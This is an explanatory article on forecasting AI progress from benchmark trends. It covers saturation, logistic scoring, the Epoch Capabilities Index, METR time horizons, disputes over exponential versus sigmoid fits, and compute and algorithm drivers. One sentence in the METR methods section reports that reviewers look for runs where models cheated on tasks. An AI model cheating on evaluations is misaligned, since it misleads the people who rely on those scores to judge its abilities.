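# Forecasting AI progress from benchmark trends, and why public perception lags behind

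## What a benchmark trend is, and why its slope can matter more than its level

Forecasting from benchmark trends means estimating what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do months or years from now. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems with one another and often with people. Forecasters plot the scores of successive systems against their release dates, fit a curve to the points, and extrapolate by extending the curve beyond the last point. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, point out that decisions about funding, regulation and safety increasingly rely on measurements of this kind. People who follow the curves often complain, based on the same kind of measurements, that nearly everyone else underrates how fast AI is improving.

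### From test items to a curve

Some benchmarks are very simple. In *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, Karnofsky (2025) gives the example of the Winograd schema, a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun. In "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big," the system has to decide whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. Each item has one right answer, the score is the percentage answered correctly, and guessing earns about 50%.

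Other benchmarks set whole jobs. SWE-bench gives AI agents (models that can use software tools and take many steps on their own) real open problems from public software projects, as Lovely (2025) explains in *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*. A program can then run tests on the repaired code. Where no program can check the result, experts or another AI model grade it. OpenAI designed GDPval, a benchmark of long professional tasks, for expert reviewers, but Kapoor and colleagues note that its results commonly come from a version graded by a language model.

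A benchmark score depends on the software around the model as well as the model itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and other parts. In a benchmark run, the surrounding software is called the harness, and it gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. A better harness can raise the score of an unchanged model, and Lovely credits harnesses with much of the progress on coding tests in 2024.

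A score can also overstate or understate a model's ability. Kapoor and colleagues explain that it may be too high because developers can train for any task precise enough to test, and because test questions leak into training data. It may be too low because an agent that could do the job is stopped by a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out) or a limit on its requests. Such errors have little effect on the slope of a trend if they stay about the same size from one model to the next. But if developers train harder for the test every year, the error grows and makes the slope too steep.

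To get a trend, forecasters usually take only the frontier models, meaning the most capable ones at each date, and plot their scores over time. Each point is a different model, so "growth" means that new models score higher than older ones, not that any single model improves with use.

Percentage scores have a maximum, so a benchmark can no longer separate the best models once they all score near it. The benchmark is then saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a saturation index, exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the highest and fifth-highest model scores divided by the gap's standard error. The standard error is roughly how much the gap would vary by chance with a different sample of test items. The index is near 1 when the gap is small relative to its standard error and near 0 when the gap is large relative to it.

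Suppose a test has 400 items, the best model scores 95% and the fifth 92%. Akhtar and colleagues reduce the influence of test size by using the square root of the number of items, here 20, in place of the full count. The standard error is then about 7.8 points, R is about 0.39 and the index is 0.86, which is high saturation on their scale. With all 400 items in the formula, the standard error falls to 1.7 points and the index to 0.05, which is low. The grade therefore depends on a choice that one could reasonably make differently. When they checked their results using the full count, only 18% of benchmarks kept the same grade, although the ranking from most to least saturated changed little. So their headline result, that nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks show saturation, supports the claim that saturation is common more safely than it supports the exact count.

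Akhtar and colleagues also distinguish saturation from two things that people confuse with it. Models may pass the human score but still differ clearly from one another, so the benchmark remains useful. Or the best models may cluster far below the maximum score, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation, and a new kind of model can end it. A flat stretch in a benchmark curve therefore does not show by itself whether AI has stopped improving or the test has run out of hard items. According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), models usually solve a test's easy items first and then the hard ones, after which researchers retire the benchmark or developers game it.

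Measuring a trend over many years requires a unit without a ceiling. A percentage cannot keep doubling, and over a benchmark's life it tends to follow an S-shaped logistic curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. According to *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*, benchmark scores also give little perspective on progress over the years because each saturated test gives way to a harder one with its own scale.

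### Level and slope

One such unit is the length of a task, measured by how long a skilled human takes to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, the horizon is estimated by timing people on the tasks, fitting a curve that relates each model's chance of success to the human time, and finding where that curve crosses 50%. METR, the non-profit institute that developed the measure, tests mostly software tasks.

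Measured in a unit like this, AI progress has a level, which is how capable systems are now, and a slope, which is how fast that is changing. One system can have a lower level than another but a steeper slope. In an invented example, System A handles tasks that take a skilled person 4 hours, and its developer's new releases double that length every 12 months. System B handles only 1-hour tasks, but its developer's releases double that length every 4 months.

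| Months from now | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| 4 | 5 hours | 2 hours |
| 8 | 6.3 hours | 4 hours |
| 12 | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 24 | 16 hours | 64 hours |
| 36 | 32 hours | 512 hours |

B is behind for the whole first year, and anyone who tries both systems during that year will rightly prefer A. At the end of the year, both can handle 8 hours of work. After that, B is ahead as long as both rates hold. After three years, A can handle a little less than a working week, while B can handle about three months of full-time work.

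A system that starts at length L and doubles every d months reaches L × 2^(t/d) after t months. A's starting length is four times B's, a lead of two doublings. B closes the gap by 1/4 − 1/12 = 1/6 of a doubling each month, so it catches up in 2 ÷ (1/6) = 12 months. If A had started at 8 hours instead of 4, B would have needed only six more months.

The number d is the doubling time, and any quantity that grows by a constant percentage has one. Kucharski, in *Exponentially counterintuitive*, gives the "rule of 72", by which a quantity growing x% a week doubles in roughly 72/x weeks. The same holds for months, so B's four-month doubling corresponds to about 18% a month. Such growth looks unimpressive at first. The review Inference compares two series that both start at 1, one adding 10 at each step and the other doubling. The adding series is larger after five steps, at 51 to 32, but after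 ten steps it has reached only 101, while the doubling series has reached 1,024.

Forecasters usually draw exponential growth on a log scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 hour to 2 is as tall as the step from 256 to 512. On this scale, both invented systems become straight lines, and B's is three times as steep. *A little bit of slope makes up for a lot of y-intercept* (Ousterhout, 2015), the transcript of a 2012 lecture to computer science students at Stanford, describes a line that starts lower than another but climbs faster and must eventually cross it. Ousterhout was discussing learning and hiring, not AI. He jokingly made an exception for anyone who expects to die before the lines cross, which illustrates the main qualification, that whether slope matters more than level depends on the date one is asking about. For a purchase this month, almost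 only level matters.

Forecasts some years out give another reason to care about slope. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) estimated that its measure doubles around every 7 months, and noted that even a tenfold error in the level would shift the arrival of a given ability by only about two years. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months at that rate.

Errors in the slope matter much more, because they compound. If B doubles every 6 months instead of every 4, it catches A after two years instead of one, and after three years it reaches 64 hours instead of 512. METR was fairly confident only that the true rate was around one to four doublings a year. Over three years, that range runs from an eightfold increase to a 4,096-fold one. How little level errors matter therefore depends on how accurate the slope estimate is and on whether the slope holds.

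### The two claims in dispute

People who emphasize these curves usually claim that the slope of past results predicts what AI systems will do next, and that the public does not see this slope.

Karnofsky stated this view cautiously in January 2025. He is a former co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, and Longterm Wiki's *Holden Karnofsky* records that he joined the AI company Anthropic the same year. He argued that AI no longer has stable, well-understood limits. Until about a decade earlier, one could name basic things that most people did easily and machines did badly. Then machines began to do them well. Researchers launched a well-known image recognition contest in 2010, and by 2015 the best system beat the stronger of two human annotators. A benchmark for transcribing phone calls lasted from 2000 to 2017.

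Karnofsky's most instructive case is the Winograd schemas. In 2016 the best entrants for a cash prize did barely better than chance. By 2019 systems had reached 90%, but critics suspected that they exploited quirks in the data. Researchers then built a harder set, filtering out items that crude pattern-matching could solve, and a 2022 model passed the human score on that set too. Karnofsky grants that systems may have reached these scores by specialising in the test, but he takes the growth of practical uses as a sign that the gains were not just an artefact.

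He infers that AI might soon be able to do almost anything a person can, so governments have to think about risks they cannot yet observe. This inference does not depend on any particular trend continuing, but it also gives no dates for when AI will gain those abilities.

Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher known for the game-playing systems AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero, went further in a September 2025 essay. According to PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*, he used two major evaluation studies, one of them METR's, to argue that capabilities were still growing exponentially. He compared talk of an AI "bubble" with early reactions to COVID-19, when, he wrote, politicians, journalists and most commentators "kept treating it as a remote possibility or a localized phenomenon" long after the trend had made the pandemic obvious.

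Critics dispute both the slope's predictive value and the benchmark itself. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls extrapolating such a trend the "trillion pound baby fallacy": an infant may double its weight in four months, but nobody expects it to keep doing so. At that rate, an eight-pound baby would pass a trillion pounds soon after its twelfth birthday. He thinks that energy, chips or the limits of training for tests could slow AI progress too. He also objects that success half the time is a low bar and that METR's tasks cover only software. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the benchmark's design doesn't support the conclusions people draw from it.

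The baby example does not prove that AI progress will slow soon. Epidemics also level off, but people who extrapolated in early 2020 were right about the next few weeks. Both cases show that forecasting from a fitted slope requires a reason to expect it to persist over the forecast period, and that this reason has to come from outside the curve.

The claim that the public lags behind is harder to define, because it can mean that people misjudge what AI can do now, misjudge how fast that is changing, judge AI from a narrow range of uses, or care too little. Any one of these could be true without the others.

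Commentators disagree about whether people overrate or underrate AI's current abilities. Lovely wrote that consumers see chatbots unable to count the letters in "strawberry" while researchers document systems that match PhD-level expertise, which would lead people to rate AI too low. *The 99th Percentile Illusion in AI* holds that people notice the most surprising outputs and overlook typical ones, which would lead them to rate it too high. Similarly, Fortune reported in October 2025 that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks public demonstrations and benchmark contests give an inflated sense of capability. One could settle the disagreement by asking people what AI can do and comparing their answers with test results.

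Misjudging the pace is a different mistake from misjudging the level. A person may know exactly that system B handles 1-hour tasks today without knowing that it is on course to handle 512-hour tasks. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* calls underestimating the speed of AI progress "exponential blindness". *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, suggests another cause: new abilities quickly come to seem normal, so even attentive people lose track of how recent they are.

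People also differ in how they use AI. By April 2026 Karpathy was complaining about the opposite error from the one that had bothered him in October. Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026) quotes him on "a growing gap in understanding of AI capability" and reports his view that many people judge AI by one session with the free version of ChatGPT. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes two typical figures, a manager who uses AI for searches and emails and considers it nice to have, and an Anthropic employee who watches new models all day and is sometimes frightened by them. The manager may be right about everything he has tried. The two differ partly because staff at the large AI companies work with new models weeks before anyone else can.

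Whether people care enough about AI is a question of attitude, and their answers are weak evidence of whether they have the facts right. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that 73% of AI experts are positive about AI's effect on jobs, compared with 23% of the American public. Someone might give the negative answer because they expect very fast progress. In September 2026, Axios wrote that most people found AI only modestly useful, in the same week that members of Congress from both parties were calling it a grave danger.

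## How scores become a curve and a curve becomes a forecast

Two careful forecasters can reach different forecasts from the same benchmark results because the method requires several choices. They have to decide how to convert percentages into a measure that can keep growing, how to put tests of different difficulty on one scale, which models to count, and which line or curve to extend.

### Why a percentage hides the slope

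Suppose that a number C measures a model's capability and that a number D, on the same scale, measures how difficult a benchmark is. Forecasters usually assume that the score follows a logistic curve:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

The number a sets how sharply the score rises with capability. Researchers call it the benchmark's slope, but "steepness" avoids confusion with the slope of progress over time. A model scores 50% when C equals D. With a = 1, five models that each improve on the last by 2 units get these scores:

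| C − D | Score | Gain over the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | – |
| −2 | 12% | 10 points |
| 0 | 50% | 38 points |
| 2 | 88% | 38 points |
| 4 | 98% | 10 points |

Capability rises at a constant pace, but someone who saw only the scores would probably conclude that progress had started slowly, sped up, and then stalled.

In principle, one can undo this distortion by converting each score to the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, ln(score/(1 − score)). The formula implies that this equals a(C − D), so the five models are evenly spaced on the new scale. But the conversion is unreliable for scores near 0% or 100%. The step from 98% to 99% represents as much capability as the step from 50% to 67%, so a few questions with wrong answer keys can change the estimate a lot.

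The scoring rule can also make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. Around 2022, researchers reported "emergent" abilities, which seemed to be absent from smaller language models and to appear abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and the model gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting credit is p^10. As p rises from 50% to 70%, 90% and 99%, the score rises from 0.1% to 2.8%, 35% and 90%. A metric that gave credit for each correct digit would have shown steady improvement.

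The jump may still matter more in practice, since a sum with one wrong digit is useless to an accountant. But a forecaster who knows in advance which smoother metric to track can use it to anticipate the jump.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Single benchmarks saturate quickly, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 of them. It adapts item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams.

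A made-up example shows how the method links scores from different tests. Two tests each have a steepness of 1, and the difficulty of the older one is set at 0. Model X scores 50% on the older test, so its capability is 0. Model Y scores 88%, so its capability is 2. Y also scores 12% on the newer test, which puts that test's difficulty 2 units above Y's capability, at 4. Model Z takes only the newer test and scores 50%, so its capability is 4. X and Z have no test in common, and the method can place Z 4 units above X, and predict that Z would score 98% on the older test, only because Y took both tests.

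With real data, the steepness of each test is also unknown and every score contains noise, so a computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the observed scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models, with about four-fifths of the possible pairs of model and benchmark missing. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, because such models provide little information for comparing the tests.

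The zero point and unit of the scale are arbitrary, because the predicted scores stay the same if you add the same number to every C and D, or if you double every C and D and halve every a. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, the harder successor to the Winograd schemas, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65.

The research institute Epoch AI maintains a public version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. For every other model, it gives an average estimate and a 90% interval for the model's position relative to those two. The index includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, since scores outside that range are weak evidence of how far the model's ability is above or below the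 test's difficulty.

Steepness explains why some benchmarks saturate much faster than others. Epoch AI compares ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and about 35 more on WeirdML. If frontier models gain 14 points a year, that takes about 11 months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML. Rapid saturation may therefore partly reflect a benchmark's steepness as well as the pace of AI progress.

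A single number per model also can't show that a model is better at some tasks than others. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher than the method predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and lower on GeoBench, a test with images. They also think the method overrates the newest and hardest benchmarks, because so few models have done well on them. And because the method treats each benchmark as one item, splitting a benchmark into two halves would make its questions count double.

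Ho and colleagues also tested the common concern that developers tune their models to well-known tests. They compared capability estimates from benchmarks on which leading developers had published results with estimates from those the developers had ignored. The first set gave estimates 0.12 units higher, roughly a fifth of a year's progress, and the difference was small enough to be chance. This is mildly reassuring about the level of the capability estimates, but it does not show whether the effect has grown over time, which would bias the slope.

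### Choosing the models and extending the line

Forecasters then choose which models to plot. They usually keep only the frontier models, which makes the chart a series of records. It can never go down, so a bad year appears only as a gap between points. A lucky score can also set a record that a slightly better model then fails to beat.

Release schedules also affect the fit. If a company divides one improvement among five small releases, it adds five data points to the chart, and an ordinary fit gives that period extra weight. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checks for this by repeating the analysis on daily values interpolated between records.

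Developers also have stronger models than they have released. In 2026 METR studied how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. In a commentary on that study, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone could suggest that progress jumped once and then continued at its old rate. He thinks that explanation no longer works when the unreleased models are included.

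The starting date of the data can change the result just as much. With models from 2023 onwards, Ho and colleagues found that the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. When they included the sparser data from earlier years, the rate fell to 0.42, with an interval of 0.37 to 0.46 that barely overlaps the first. The choice of tasks also matters. When METR (2026) revised its task collection, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

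Ho and colleagues extend the line at 0.55 units a year, which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Three more years at that rate would bring capability to around 4.4 in October 2028. To make this number easier to interpret, they fitted a relation between capability and METR's time horizon, in which a year's progress makes the horizon 7.6 times as long. The projected horizon is then 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. This is more than a tenfold range in task length, though the interval looks modest in capability units.

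Even that interval leaves out the main risk. For a straight line, the standard error of a single forecast is

s × √(1 + 1/n + (t − m)²/S)

where s is the typical scatter around the line, n the number of models, t the forecast date, m the average release date, and S the sum of the squared distances between the release dates and m. Take twelve models released three months apart. The standard error is 1.14s at the date of the last model and 1.80s three years later. The interval is then only 58% wider, although the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back.

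It widens so slowly because the formula assumes that the line is straight and will stay straight. That assumption can fail. Ho and colleagues calculated that an extrapolation made in September 2024 would have somewhat underestimated the following year's progress, because developers were then beginning to release reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. They deliberately chose that date as the worst case.

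### Several curves through the same points

The early part of a logistic curve is almost impossible to tell from an exponential. If the two start out together, the percentage by which the logistic curve falls below the exponential equals the percentage of its ceiling that it has reached. The gap is 5% when the logistic curve is at 5% of its ceiling and grows to 50% at half the ceiling, the inflection point where growth stops speeding up.

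Measurement error easily hides a gap of this size until late in the trend. METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% only because METR changed its tasks and testing setup. A logistic trend would have to be more than a third of the way to its ceiling before the exponential exceeded it by 55%, and it could then double only about one and a half more times before reaching that ceiling.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani used this ambiguity to challenge METR in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026). METR had reported that a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) fitted to its data would not reach its inflection point until far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted their own sigmoid to the time horizons of 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Its inflection point was 6 June 2025, so on this fit growth had already begun to slow.

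Ge and colleagues' curve had an average squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. The gap is less impressive than it looks, because the two curves were fitted differently. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts the same for a model with a one-minute horizon as for one with a two-hour horizon. Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the horizon itself, where the few most recent models outweigh all the others, and then judged both curves by that standard. Their curve also has three parameters to METR's two, and they tested it on the same points they had used to fit it. They acknowledge these problems and say they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. The evidence for the bend is also thin, since only three of the 15 models came out after the supposed inflection point.

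Later data do not support a plateau from June 2025. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the fit implied that horizons would level off at about twice their mid-2025 value, or a few hours. METR later estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in the same month as the paper. Epoch AI finds that the ECI frontier has risen linearly since September 2024. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still reports fast progress. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that growth remains exponential for some capabilities, while models do worse on tasks that need judgement. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that horizons on companies' real research tasks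 have grown much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's curve, but that would not show that METR's curve itself has bent.

These results bear less on Ge and colleagues' second model, which treats capability as the product of two technologies, the base model and reasoning, each with its own sigmoid. The base model's inflection point falls in November 2024 and reasoning's in June 2026. This model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then levels off. METR's November update counts against it, but a few months of data cannot settle much.

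The idea behind the second model is useful even if its dates turn out to be wrong. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of staggered sigmoids can keep growing roughly exponentially until the last one levels off. In the simplified version they analyse, growth slows somewhat each time a component levels off. But in 2024, progress sped up on most of the measures that Epoch AI examined. In this framework, a speed-up requires a new component to arrive, as reasoning did. Anyone who extends the exponential for many years is therefore assuming that more such components will arrive in time.

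### "It must flatten some day"

Growth has to stop eventually, but the essayist Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026) that this doesn't tell us when. United Nations demographers repeatedly forecast that falling birth rates were about to level off, but the rates kept falling. Official energy forecasts wrongly predicted, year after year, that the growth of solar power would stall. Alexander puts Ge and colleagues first in his list of such errors because the next model released did not follow their curve.

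These cases show that people often expect a trend to flatten sooner than it does. But he chose them because the predictions were wrong, and one could also collect trends that flattened when people predicted. He describes one trend that did flatten, the airspeed record, which has stood at about 3,500 km/h since the last new type of engine reached its limit.

Alexander recommends "Lindy's Law" to forecasters who have no idea what drives a trend. Under this rule, a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. In its simplest form, if a trend has lasted A years, the chance that it ends within the next t years is t/(A + t). He dates the current era of AI from 2019, so it has lasted seven years, and the chance that it ends within the next two is 2/9, or 22%.

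That number is sensitive to the starting date. Alexander says to count from the last time the trend changed shape, and Epoch AI's data show a change around September 2024. Counting from then, 20 months before his essay, raises the chance of another change within two years from 22% to about 55%. That change could be a further acceleration, since the rule doesn't predict its direction. Using the rule also means assuming that we encounter the trend at a random point in its life, but people tend to write about trends when they are steep.

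Alexander is right that anyone who expects AI to level off before a particular point should explain why it would happen then, but his rule gives much weaker support for the claim that the trend will continue.

### Does "exponential" describe AI or the measure?

Arguments about the shape of a curve assume that the vertical axis has equal steps, like the centimetres on a ruler. It is far from clear that any measure of AI capability has equal steps.

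Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that equal gains on the ECI should, in theory, be equally impressive, so a rise from 100 to 110 should match one from 140 to 150. When the index was launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. The same series of models therefore follows a straight line when plotted in ECI points and an exponential curve when plotted in hours of time horizon.

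Benchmark results cannot show which of the two is right. Define a new measure H = exp(C) and put it into the logistic formula. The score becomes

score = H^a / (H^a + exp(aD))

and every predicted score stays exactly as it was. METR's formula has this form, with H as the model's time horizon and exp(D) as the time that a human needs for the task. If C rises by the same amount every year, H grows exponentially. The logistic shape is an assumption too. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which spaces the models differently, and it fitted the scores about equally well.

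Measuring progress by the hours a task takes people may exaggerate the gains. Harder tasks may take people exponentially longer, in which case steady gains in skill would show up as doublings. Small gains in reliability can have the same effect, as Sinha and colleagues argued in 2025 (cited by Ge and colleagues). If each step of a task succeeds 99% of the time, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row. Halving the error rate to 0.5% raises that to 138 steps. If capability were proportional to hours, each doubling would be as big an advance as all earlier progress combined, which is hard to believe of a single new version of a model.

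People also design new benchmarks around what current models can almost do. Since 2024, many new tests have covered mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. Part of the acceleration that several measures show in 2024 might therefore come from a change in the tests. The ECI and time horizons both show this acceleration, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems if both changed their tests in the same way.

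For many forecasts, though, the problem of unequal steps matters little. A prediction of when models will complete week-long software tasks gives the same date whether the chart shows hours or their logarithm, because relabelling the axis does not change when the curve crosses a given level. Likewise, if reasoning models pass through a given level twice as fast as other models did, they do so on any smooth scale. Hours also have meaning outside the test, since employers pay for them.

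Claims about AI progress don't hold up if they leave out the measure. "AI is improving exponentially" may be true of time horizons and false of the ECI, and there is no further fact about capability, at least none that anyone can yet measure, that would settle which description is better.

### What keeps a trend going, and what could break it

Many curves fit the points, so justifying any one of them requires an account of what produces the scores. One source of progress is compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Ho and colleagues describe its effect with the formula C = k × ln(F) + b, where F is training compute, k is the return on compute, and b represents the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Meta's LLaMA models. The models within each family differ in size but share a training recipe. At that value, ten times as much compute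 adds 0.39 units to C, or about eight months of progress at the recent rate.

The other source of growth in the formula is better algorithms. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.3 units a year, which is equivalent to needing one-sixth as much compute each year for the same capability. The remaining growth, roughly 0.25 of the yearly 0.55 units, would require compute to grow about 4.5-fold a year. If compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, the slope would drop by a little under half. In practice it would probably drop further, because researchers need compute to try out new algorithms.

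These figures are rough, and the yearly saving in compute ranges from nothing to 50-fold depending on the model family. But they let forecasters judge whether the trend will continue partly from outside evidence, such as how many chips and data centres companies are paying for. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review, identifies compute, investment and scaling laws (the regular relation between compute and performance) as the inputs with real predictive value, but describes the forecasting methods built on them as immature. Language models drafted most of the review's text under human direction.

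Changes in training methods are harder to foresee. The speed-up of 2024 coincided with much heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* argues that this gave progress a temporary boost. As long as reinforcement learning uses only a small share of compute, developers can expand it much faster than their total compute budget. If it starts at 1% of a fixed budget and grows tenfold a year, it takes up the whole budget after two years. The post therefore predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027.

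No such slowdown had appeared by late 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's study inside Anthropic found that the company's models had improved, on Anthropic's own index, 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster compute growth was not the cause, and very tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in the research itself. If that is right, the causes of the trend have changed again, and past compute growth is a worse guide to the next few years than it used to be.

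METR also saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data for the following 12 months. This is the most direct evidence that the trend will continue, because METR could examine unreleased models and internal records. But it is hard to check, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, according to Infobae. Infobae also reports that METR had little confidence in the conclusion and that its view of the obstacles had changed several times during the work.

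Several things could still change the trend. Shortages of money, electricity or chips could limit the growth of compute. Researchers could fail to find a successor to reasoning when its gains run out. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, so the benchmark scores in a forecast could keep rising while progress slows in work that nobody can grade quickly. Companies and governments could also choose to slow down, as Anthropic's chief executive urged in 2026. The curve could instead get steeper if AI systems do more of the research.

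A forecaster would need time to notice such a break. Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and found that, with moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. But it also falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, when the simulated pace had not changed.

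## Trends in the length of tasks that AI can complete

METR's time horizon has become the best-known trend in AI, and investors and researchers study it for signs that progress is speeding up or slowing down. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, METR has about 30 staff in Berkeley, California, and gets most of its money from private philanthropies. The major AI companies give it computing credits but no money.

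METR still needs those companies' cooperation for some of its work. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics see this dependence as a weakness of METR's heavily redacted study of Anthropic. Time horizons are easier for outsiders to check, because METR measures public models and publishes its code and data. Two independent re-analyses came out in the autumn of 2026.

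### How METR measures a time horizon

METR begins with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has written instructions, for example to implement a function or train a classifier, and a program that checks whether the result is good enough.

METR then pays skilled professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI models. About four people typically attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times only. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the task counts as a two-hour task.

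These people come to each task without knowing the project. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour task is therefore one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already worked on the project would probably need less time.

Next, METR runs each AI model in a harness six times on each of the same tasks. Programs and human reviewers look for runs where the model cheated, and the reviewers correct the scores.

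The last step is to fit a curve that relates success to human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's original formula as

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

where p is the model's chance of success and t is the human time. The number α rises with the model's ability, and β sets how much each doubling of the task's length hurts. At a 50% chance of success the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is t = 2^(α/β). At 80% the left side is ln 4, or 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter by 1.39/β doublings.

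A model's 50% and 80% time horizons can be far apart. For OpenAI's GPT-5, METR's original results were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as relayed by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. The gap is about 2.5 doublings, which makes β about 0.57. On that curve, GPT-5 would succeed on 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often misread it as how long a model can work alone. On the tasks they complete, AI agents are typically several times faster than people. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

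### The series and its revisions

METR's March 2025 paper, by Kwa and colleagues, found that an exponential fitted frontier models' time horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. METR has kept using the exponential because it has seen no sign of slowing, although Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to the same kind of data.

In January 2026 METR replaced its original suite of 170 tasks with Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), which has 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, usually because a task was confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The table gives METR's 50% horizons on both suites. The value for Claude Opus 4.6 is from METR's site, as reported by Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

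| Model | Released | Original suite | TH1.1 | Interval on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.9 hours | 1.0 hours | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.6 hours | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
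| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 hours | 5–66 hours |

The new tasks lowered GPT-4's estimated horizon and raised GPT-5's. Over the 29 months between the two models, the estimated horizon doubled 4.7 times on the original suite and 5.9 times on TH1.1. The estimated doubling time therefore fell from 6.2 months to 4.9, although neither model had changed.

METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and says it had no rigid rule for choosing them. There is no official population of software tasks to sample from at random, so a doubling time is always specific to the suite of tasks used to measure it.

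The revision had different effects on METR's doubling times, depending on which models it counted:

| Models counted | Original suite | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |
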